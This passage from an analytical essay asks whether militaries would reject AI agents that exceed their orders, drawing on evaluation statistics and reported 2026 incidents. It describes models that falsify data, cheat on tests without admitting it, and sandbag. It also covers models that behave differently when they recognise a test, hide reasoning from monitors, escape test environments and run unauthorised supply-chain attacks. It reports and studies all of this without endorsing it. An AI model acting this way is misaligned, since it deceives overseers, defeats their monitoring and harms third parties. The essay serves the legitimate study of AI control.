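| Ninety-nine in a hundred | 3 | 63% |

The last row uses the exact formula because 3/n is too rough for so few trials. Every row gives an upper limit, so the agent's real failure rate could be zero in all of them. The tester doesn't know f or which trials belong to the informative group.

The difference can change the decision. The invented weapon from the start of the comparison was worth 10 units to an army and had a substitute worth 6. It did 2 units of political damage, and a further 30 units of harm when it failed. The army should therefore abandon it if it fails more than about 7 per cent of the time. The same 300 clean results justify keeping the weapon if they mean that its true failure rate is at most 1 per cent, but leave the decision open if the rate could be as high as 10 per cent.

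### Rare failures and failures that look like success

Some failures are too rare for a test of ordinary size to catch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes how OpenAI and others tested the model, includes an example from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. In a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. If that is the true rate, a test of 300 runs has a 60 per cent chance of missing the behaviour. The earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100 runs, so a very small test was enough to expose it. Making failures rarer through training is an improvement, but the remaining failures become harder to find.

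Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 further runs where the instructions explained what harm inaccurate data would do. That difference is far too large to be due to chance. A tester who happened to include the explanation would have seen no false labels and missed the fault.

A failure may also look like a success. The UK's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested tried what it calls cheating, which means reaching a goal by unintended or unauthorised means. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates for five models in tests of hacking skill, from 7.8 per cent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. The models did not reliably admit it when asked, and often did not mention it in the reasoning they wrote while working. A commander who had ordered an agent to shut down an enemy radar would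 see that the radar was off, but might not learn that the agent had gone through a hospital's network to do it.

### Agents that recognise a test

Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness, or whether a model recognises tests, by having another model search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Apollo did this for Astra across six test environments. Astra made such remarks in 41.1 per cent of samples, against 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 at the same level of reasoning effort, and the figure rose to 50.6 per cent when Astra reasoned for as long as it could. Apollo had three days to test Astra and could read its reasoning for two of them. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

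A model can recognise a test without saying so. If models always said so, the damage would be modest, because losing half the trials only doubles the limit, as the table shows. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by AISI of two Claude models. When AISI asked after each interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 per cent of the time and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, only 12.5 per cent. Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested unprompted in just 2.3 per cent of cases, down from 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that awareness was falling. The question may itself have prompted some of the answers, so the 45.5 per cent does not show how often Opus 4.6 had the thought while it was working.

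Researchers hope to get round this by reading a model's internal activity instead of its words. To test that idea, Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model with 27 billion parameters to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, and to leave any mention of this out of its reasoning. They then used the sign to check whether three families of methods could detect the same recognition from the model's internal activity. None did consistently better than chance. Detection ought to have been easier here because the model was trained for the experiment and its cues were conspicuous, so the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to check a more capable model this way.

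Recognition matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence that it does is mixed. Apollo and OpenAI studied this in September 2025. According to Donnelly and colleagues, adding or removing thoughts about being tested in a model's reasoning changed how often it acted covertly, which is good evidence that such thoughts affect behavior. A similar 2026 experiment on open models found small effects at most, and in other work the direction of the effect varied by model. The nine-in-ten calculation therefore describes a bad case rather than a typical one.

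The trend is still unfavourable. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models recognise tests more often, in several families of models that anyone can download. Agents can also find clues in the test environment. In April 2026 AISI put an agent in an isolated environment and tried to conceal where it was. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

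### The simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra

AISI tested Astra before its release to see whether it would repeat the kind of behaviour seen in that summer's incidents. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI describes giving the model a hard hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet by inventing the reply to everything Astra did, so no real system was at risk. AISI also switched off the filters that normally block hacking to see what the model would attempt without them.

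Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people use. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against correct security reviews. OpenAI gives a lower figure from AISI's work, 12 per cent (60 of 499 runs). The two figures may come from different sets of runs or different definitions of an attack.

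When AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was out of bounds, the count fell from 60 to 2 in 500 runs. Clear orders evidently help a great deal, but a smaller test could easily miss a rate of two in 500. At that rate, 300 runs would show no attack about 30 per cent of the time.

OpenAI's own test of whether a model would leave its assigned target gave the opposite result to AISI's. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a second flag in a nearby service that the model had no permission to attack. At maximum effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on that service 55.4 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. An army choosing between the two models would have picked Astra based on OpenAI's test and Sol based on AISI's. Spotting the trap does not seem to explain Astra's restraint, because its comments on the test were mostly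 about whether the task was impossible. More probably, Astra had a habit of leaving nearby services alone that did not extend to strangers' software on the internet. OpenAI warns that Astra's score of zero does not show it would respect every boundary.

AISI regards simulation awareness as the main limitation of its result. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only because it knew that nobody could be hurt, then 29.2 per cent exaggerates the danger. Recognising a test can make a model look worse as well as better. That possibility is only partly reassuring, because an agent that misbehaves only in simulations is safe only as long as it can tell them from real situations, and Claude Mythos 5 harmed real systems after persuading itself that they were simulated.

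### Reasons to expect failures to show

The best argument against all this is that people did notice the incidents of 2026. AISI had one of its own that July. It had run a single exercise 122 times across several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the filters on their hacking, and a test run under those conditions is supposed to find failures. The software developer Simon Willison thought the attacks entirely unsurprising given that setup.

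Responding within an hour of discovery is good, but it does not show how quickly AISI would have discovered a subtler failure. The known incidents are also a biased sample, because they exclude any that nobody noticed. Anthropic found its three breaches only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. But the developers had kept records of old runs and could search them months later, whereas Foulkes had no record of where each cylinder's gas had gone.

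Developers and outside testers do find faults before release, as AISI did with Astra. OpenAI still released the model, with filters designed to block such attacks and automatic monitoring of its tool use. The British did much the same with gas after Loos. This response is reasonable if the safeguards work, but it means that even a visible failure may lead to repairs rather than rejection.

Software also has an advantage over all earlier weapons because testers can run it again with one thing changed. AISI altered the wording of the limits and repeated the exercise 500 times. A general could not repeat the gas attack at Loos with a different wind to find out whether that would have saved it.

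OpenAI took this furthest by having Astra redo the last step of 54,218 tasks that the company's staff had given to earlier models, each in a simulated copy of the original setting. A monitoring model flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 cases, about one in 1,600, compared with 73 for Sol. In one case, Astra was asked to investigate duplicate notifications, but it found a service's secret key and used it to read the company's messages. Realistic tasks also seem harder to recognise as tests. Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of them, far below Apollo's figure. When a model was asked to pick out the original run from the rerun, it wrongly chose the rerun 42.6 per cent of the time, while guessing would give 50 per cent. The model that Donnelly and colleagues built showed a similar pattern, marking over 90 per cent of questions from a standard knowledge exam as tests, but only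 about 1 per cent or less of the tasks in two tests designed for agents.

Replaying real work is the best available answer to the problem of recognition, but it would be hard for an army to copy. OpenAI had tens of thousands of ordinary office tasks to replay. An army has exercises and perhaps the records of a recent war, but no records of past attacks on the enemy it will fight next. That enemy will also try to mislead the agent in ways that no replay contains. Once the agent is inside a foreign network, its owner may have little evidence of what it did except the agent's own account, because the victim will not report the damage to the attacker.

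Inspection is getting harder too. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than that of earlier models. When testers told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning, it sometimes wrote much less, and occasionally escaped detection as a result. When asked, it could also deliberately do badly on a test without being caught. Most of this evidence comes from experiments in which OpenAI encouraged the model to evade its monitors, so it shows what Astra can do rather than what it tends to do. But OpenAI can no longer promise that the model could not hide a fault, and a buyer who relies on inspection needs that assurance.

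A clean record also doesn't carry over when the developer replaces the model. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that by December AISI had tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a simulated company network with strong defences. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra broke in on every completed run, while Sol failed every time. A model that can do so much more than its predecessor has new ways to exceed its orders, so the count of informative trials has to restart from zero. However, a mistake in the network's router made the test easier than AISI intended, because the models could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

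## Whether armed forces would refuse AI agents they cannot control

In 2026 the Pentagon stopped using an AI model because the company that made it would not lift certain limits on its use. Meanwhile the US Army used AI agents on its own networks, with people checking their work, and planned to relax those checks in stages. Neither decision shows whether an armed force would reject a more capable agent because it exceeded its orders. That probably depends on how much a more limited agent could do instead.

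### Reasons to expect refusal

A commander planning an operation needs to know roughly what each part of the force will do, so an agent that departs from its orders is a problem however clever it is. US Army Cyber Command, which runs and defends the Army's networks and attacks enemy ones, seems to take this view. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports an October talk by the command's leader, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank. The command began in April with agents for a few jobs, such as data engineer, and has since planned a full defensive team of agents. Eubank said that "all work right now is safeguarded with a human in the loop." Human operators check the agents' work every day, retrain them when necessary and give them more freedom as they prove themselves.

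The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* cites a speaker who said that no agent had strayed so far and credited the tight limits on what each one may do. This record is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks the agents had done, or whether they behaved differently because people were watching.

An agent that gets out of control may also harm its owner before anyone else, because it starts inside the owner's networks and uses the owner's passwords. The Army's Project Griffin aims to build agents that respond automatically to attacks on its networks. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026) quotes an Army official who feared that vulnerable agents "roaming around" would give an enemy another way in. An agent that mistook harmless activity for an attack could also cut off the Army's own computers during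 a battle. The Army's existing monitoring system detects malicious activity with a success rate of roughly 90 per cent, but that figure does not show how often it raises false alarms.

In the incidents of 2026, though, outsiders such as Hugging Face suffered most. For an army, damage to outsiders would mostly add to the political and legal consequences (P in the rule) rather than to the harm to its own side (H). If its agent disrupted an ally's hospital, the army would face a diplomatic row. But if the agent went too far inside a nuclear-armed rival's networks, the rival might retaliate and harm the army's own side.

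Armies have occasionally dropped a weapon on their own because it endangered the soldiers who carried it. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), written by Scharre and Lamberth for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, gives an example. Germany withdrew its sawback bayonet in the First World War after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers they caught with one. The harm to its own soldiers was very direct, but Germany also gave up almost nothing, because an ordinary bayonet did nearly the same job.

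### Companies that held their models back

Developers of AI agents have already shown some restraint. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety work because an unreleased model had escaped its test environment. The company paused again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet.

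The September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During that time, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted environments. The agents found flaws in open-source software and badly configured services that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these problems and resumed training on 1 October.

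Outsiders could not fully confirm that the repairs had worked. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every weakness affecting its product safeguards, but they had not verified this.

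Anthropic also halted external cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk training environments, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, is closer to the choice an army would face. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to exceed its permissions without checking back. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it was also better at completing complex tasks. OpenAI therefore held back a more capable agent largely because it was worse at keeping to its limits.

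OpenAI is a company, however, and its customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra, which presumably did most of what they wanted. The new model was therefore worth little more than its best substitute (V − S was small). By December AISI had already tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. A company that waits a few months may lose sales, but an army that waits during a war may lose ground or lives. OpenAI was also answering to several governments for its earlier incidents, which gave it a reason for caution that an army working in secret would not have.

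The pauses still affect armed forces indirectly, because the American military buys its most capable models from these companies and cannot use a model that the developer refuses to supply. But a government can put pressure on a supplier, as one did with Anthropic.

### The model the Pentagon removed

American news coverage up to November 2026 seems to include no case of the Pentagon withdrawing an AI agent because it was unpredictable, or restricting one beyond general precautions such as Army Cyber Command's. Another country's defence ministry may have done so, and a classified programme can end without outsiders hearing about it.

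In the closest case, that of Anthropic's Claude, the Pentagon complained of too many restrictions on the model rather than too few. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, then declared the company a "supply-chain risk". iTnews' *AI contract restrictions could threaten military missions, US official says* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, was alarmed to find dozens of restrictions in the contracts for AI models that combat commands were using. He believed that a model could "just stop in the middle of an operation" if an operator broke the terms. He did not name the supplier, but Claude was the only model on the department's classified systems at the time.

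Michael wanted the department to have control in the sense of deciding when its tools stopped. A ministry that insists on this with a supplier may well insist that an agent obey it too, but it may also demand that the supplier remove limits that would have kept the agent within bounds. The dispute seems to have been partly about who set the terms, since OpenAI's chief executive suggested that the Pentagon had accepted similar restrictions in a deal with OpenAI signed hours later.

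Removing Claude took longer than the Pentagon had planned. According to *AI kompanija rekla „ne“ Pentagonu*, an article in the Serbian newspaper Kurir, the department announced in February that it would finish by the end of August, but officials were still using Claude in late September, including to support operations against Iran. One reason was Claude's connection to Maven, a system run by the company Palantir that organises intelligence for analysts. The Pentagon therefore went on using a product it had called a security risk. A ministry that decided an agent was unpredictable after building it into its work might be just as slow to remove it.

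### Reasons to expect acceptance

Armed forces expect a great deal from AI. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write that AI is now central to American warfighting, citing Central Command's use of Claude through Maven in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. In a January memorandum, quoted in Savage Minds' critical commentary *Perilous Surrender*, Hegseth called for an "AI-first" force. His department has also planned to give AI tools to more than three million soldiers, civilian staff and contractors. These plans don't prove that the department wants agents it cannot control, since many of the tools produce an answer for a person to read.

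The argument from speed applies more directly to agents. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, described Project Griffin as a response to the possibility of thousands of autonomous attacks at once. If 1,000 attacks arrived every hour and a person needed three minutes to approve each reply, the approvals would take 3,000 minutes of work an hour, enough to occupy 50 people working without breaks. An army short of trained staff would be tempted to drop the approvals.

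Pugh also argued that hostile users would exploit AI whatever rules the United States adopted. "We can't shy away from fully embracing the technology because of potential fears," he said. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) judged that military spending on AI was then too small to count as an arms race, but warned that states which believed they were in one might cut corners on testing. The spending judgment is five years old and may no longer hold, but the warning has become more relevant because officials such as Pugh now cite a rival's progress as a reason to move faster.

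The American government has refused to slow AI development. According to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), President Trump told a summit of Pacific leaders in November 2026 that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology, which his administration calls super intelligence. He also said it had some bad elements and needed careful management. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the firms to police themselves. The accord is voluntary and covers how companies run their laboratories, not how armies use the models.

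The US government has been more willing to talk to China. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that in September Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that the two governments would begin regular talks by November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected them to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But at the September meeting Trump also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

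After the two presidents met again in November, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions and that a human should always be involved. This is the American account, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement may not cover an agent's intrusion into a computer network, which may not count as a major military action. It could also be met by an officer who approves an operation at the start but has little influence over what an agent does several hours later.

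Armed forces may also accept an uncontrollable agent without realising it. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that a targeting system trained in one setting will give confident but wrong answers in another, and that its operators cannot be relied on to notice in time. It adds that people supervising a fast system under pressure tend to trust it. ARI wants tighter rules, so it has a reason to stress such failures, but OpenAI and Anthropic took a long time to find theirs, which is consistent with such failures being hard to notice.

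Even an obvious accident may not persuade armed forces to give up a system. In 2017 the American destroyer John S. McCain collided with a tanker, killing ten sailors, after its crew became confused about the ship's computerised controls. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, notes that navies still rely on navigation software like the McCain's. This may be reasonable, since a ship has to be steered somehow and a navy can correct a confusing control. But it suggests that a navy will first try to repair dangerous software.

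Eubank's plan could have a similar result. He asked, "How do we incrementally reduce the guardrails over time?" If the Army relaxes the limits a little whenever its agents perform well, it may never face a single decision about whether to accept an agent it cannot control. Moving in small steps is a sensible precaution when failures are visible and start small, but it offers less protection against an agent that behaves well until it has enough access to do serious damage.

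### Whether states could restrain one another

Lamberth and Scharre separate whether states want to restrict a weapon from whether they can. The first depends on the balance between the weapon's military value and its horribleness. Both factors weigh against restricting AI agents, since many officers expect them to be very valuable and none has yet caused an atrocity that would turn the public against them. For the second, they give four conditions: the rule has to be clear, states have to be able to obey it, they have to be able to check on one another, and few states should need to agree.

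A ban on open-ended agents would be much less clear than a ban on gas, because two governments could honestly disagree about whether a particular agent was open-ended.

Obeying the rule might be harder still, because a state could break it by accident, as the German bombers did over London in 1940. A government might promise to keep its agents out of a rival's power stations and then find that one had entered a station to complete another task. The rival could not easily tell this from a deliberate attack. The agents' tendency to exceed orders is the main reason to restrict them, but it also makes an agreement about them more fragile.

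Verification is difficult because inspectors cannot see from the outside what software a weapon runs. If a government did let them examine the software, it could install a different version after they left. Lamberth and Scharre suggest several ways round this:

- Inspectors could leave devices that report any change to the software, though a harmless update just before a crisis might then look like cheating.
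- States could build the permitted software into hardware that nobody can alter.
- They could limit physical features, for instance by banning all small armed drones instead of only the autonomous ones.
- They could agree on how autonomous ships must behave near other ships, which a rival can watch.
- They could control the specialised chips that developers need to train the largest models.

Most of these would work better for drones and ships than for an agent inside a computer network, which has no size or range to measure and is meant to go undetected. Controls on chips could limit which countries train the most capable agents, but they would do little to limit what a country tells its agents to do, because running a trained model takes far fewer chips than training it. The small number of countries able to train the most advanced models is more promising, but stolen or published models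 could spread to others.

Lamberth and Scharre also think states may find it easier to ban a weapon before their armies depend on it. The Pentagon's trouble in removing Claude suggests that this moment has passed for AI that analyses intelligence, but it may not have passed for agents that act by themselves. Eubank said in October that one question for the Army was whether people were ready to let an agent take action at all.

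This theory covers agreements between states, in which each side holds back partly because the other does. An army does not need an agreement to reject equipment that endangers its own soldiers. Even if a treaty on AI agents is unlikely, armies may still refuse some of the agents developers offer them.

### Danzig's prediction

Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the US Navy, expects armed forces to accept the risk. In the executive summary of *Technology Roulette* (2018), his CNAS report on loss of control, he argues that military superiority is not the same as security. New technologies are complex and opaque, and they affect one another in unplanned ways, so they will produce accidents, unexpected effects and opportunities for sabotage. Superiority may deter attacks but not accidents. Rivals also tend to copy innovations quickly, and they may be less careful with them. As a result, the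 risk of losing control grows as the United States succeeds in staying ahead. Danzig concludes that the American national security establishment "will lose control of what it creates" on a number of occasions.

He does not think a human supervisor will solve the problem, and describes the benefit of keeping people involved as small and declining. In an interview published in Breaking Defense's *Why a Human in the Loop Can't Control AI* (2018), he warned that by the time a decision reaches the operator, it is probably too late to prevent a mistake. He wanted engineers to build safeguards into a machine when they design it. For AI agents, this would favour limiting what an agent can reach over having a person approve its requests. Such limits are close to the idea of a bounded agent.

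Danzig also argues that nobody can estimate these risks reliably. If he is right, an army cannot calculate H, the expected harm to its own side, with any confidence. It can measure an agent's successes in every exercise, but the agent's most serious failures may not have happened yet. A cautious officer might assume the worst, but one under pressure to keep up with a rival will probably give more weight to the successes, because those are the figures available.

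The incidents of 2026 support Danzig's prediction that developers would lose control, although he was writing about the military and the incidents involved companies. His evidence is less helpful on whether armed forces would refuse a technology they cannot control, because he draws his lessons from nuclear weapons, aviation and digital systems, all of which armed forces found too useful to abandon. He does not include biological weapons, which the United States gave up.

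His point about copying also weakens the case for refusing agents alone. If other countries will build open-ended agents anyway, an army that refuses them is still exposed to accidents involving those countries' agents. Refusal would reduce that danger only if it persuaded a rival to follow, as Bush's cuts helped persuade Gorbachev in 1991. Pugh evidently thinks this unlikely today. Danzig proposes helping rivals control their technology through shared reporting systems and emergency plans. The warning channel between Washington and Beijing is a modest example.

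### Whether a bounded agent is a close enough substitute

By 1969 the United States had nuclear weapons, which did almost everything its generals might have wanted from biological weapons, and did it faster. A bounded AI agent will seldom do the job better than the open-ended agent it replaces. It may be the same model with tighter limits, so most improvements in one will also improve the other. The choice between them depends on how much less useful the limits make the agent.

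Armies have given up one version of a weapon before while keeping a more limited one. The CNAS study attributes the success of the ban on blinding lasers partly to its narrow scope, which still allows armies to use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily. In the 1990s, the United States likewise planned to destroy most of its long-lasting mines but kept all its self-destructing ones. In both cases, the limited version had much the same effect on the battlefield.

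This is less clear for agents. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished, but worse at staying within its authorised scope. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its scope while still letting it push through obstacles. This is the most direct evidence that limiting an agent makes it less effective, though it comes from one model and doesn't show how much less. Some limits may be easy to impose, since the clearer instructions that prevented nearly all of GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks took almost no effort to write.

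The rule for comparing cases can be adapted to this choice. Let a be the share of missions in which the open-ended agent succeeds and b the share in which the bounded agent does. Let r be the extra share of missions in which the open-ended agent exceeds its orders, and c the cost of one such failure, measured in successful missions and including any political damage. The army gains from choosing the open-ended agent only if

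a − b > r × c

The next table uses invented numbers to show how the answer could differ between two tasks.

| Task | Open-ended agent succeeds | Bounded agent succeeds | Extra failures | Cost at which the army should switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defending its own network | 95 in 100 | 90 in 100 | 2 in 100 | 2.5 successes per failure |
| Attacking a foreign network | 60 in 100 | 20 in 100 | 2 in 100 | 20 successes per failure |

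The two open-ended agents in this example are equally hard to control. In defence, the army should choose the bounded agent if one failure does more harm than two and a half successes do good. In attack, a failure would have to do eight times as much harm to justify the same choice.

Bounded agents are probably more useful for defending a network than for attacking one. An army knows its own network and can list what an agent may do there, such as isolating a computer or blocking an address. The agent can then take these steps at once, without waiting for 50 people to approve every reply. In a foreign network, nobody can list the useful steps in advance. The only way in may run through a company that the agent has no permission to touch, and an agent that respects this limit will fail. But a mistake in a foreign network is probably also more dangerous, because the victim might treat it as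 an act of war. An army that took this risk seriously could still prefer the bounded agent for attack.

An army that chose a bounded agent could easily reverse that decision. Reopening the American biological weapons plant at Pine Bluff would have taken years, but loosening an agent's permissions might take an afternoon. An army could therefore keep its agents bounded in peacetime and remove the limits when a war went badly, much as states bordering Russia returned to landmines when they felt threatened.

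### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful evidence would come from exercises in which an army gave the same model the same missions with and without tight limits. The army would need to record whether each mission succeeded, how long it took and every time the agent exceeded its orders. To catch rare failures, it would need thousands of runs that the agent did not recognise as tests. If the agent succeeded about as often with tight limits, the army would have a good reason to use the limited version instead.

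A buyer would also have to check that the agent really was bounded. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", in which the buyer tells an agent to stop, then confirms that it has lost access to every system and has stopped acting. The article recommends testing agents in groups, because agents that seem safe alone may behave differently together. It also warns that telling an agent to stop achieves little if the agent can still use its tools. The drill tests only whether people can stop an agent, so an agent could pass it and still exceed its scope before anyone told it to stop. In a foreign network, programs that the agent had already installed might also remain after its tools were cut off.

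How armed forces respond to a failure will reveal more than their written policies. If Army Cyber Command tightened its limits again after an agent strayed, and kept them tight even when the work slowed, this would suggest that its officers valued control above performance. If it fixed the fault and went on loosening the limits, it would be doing what the British did with gas after Loos.

If an armed force withdrew an AI agent that had performed no better than a bounded one, this would be weak evidence of military restraint, because the force would have lost nothing. The evidence would be much stronger if the agent had clearly outperformed its replacement.
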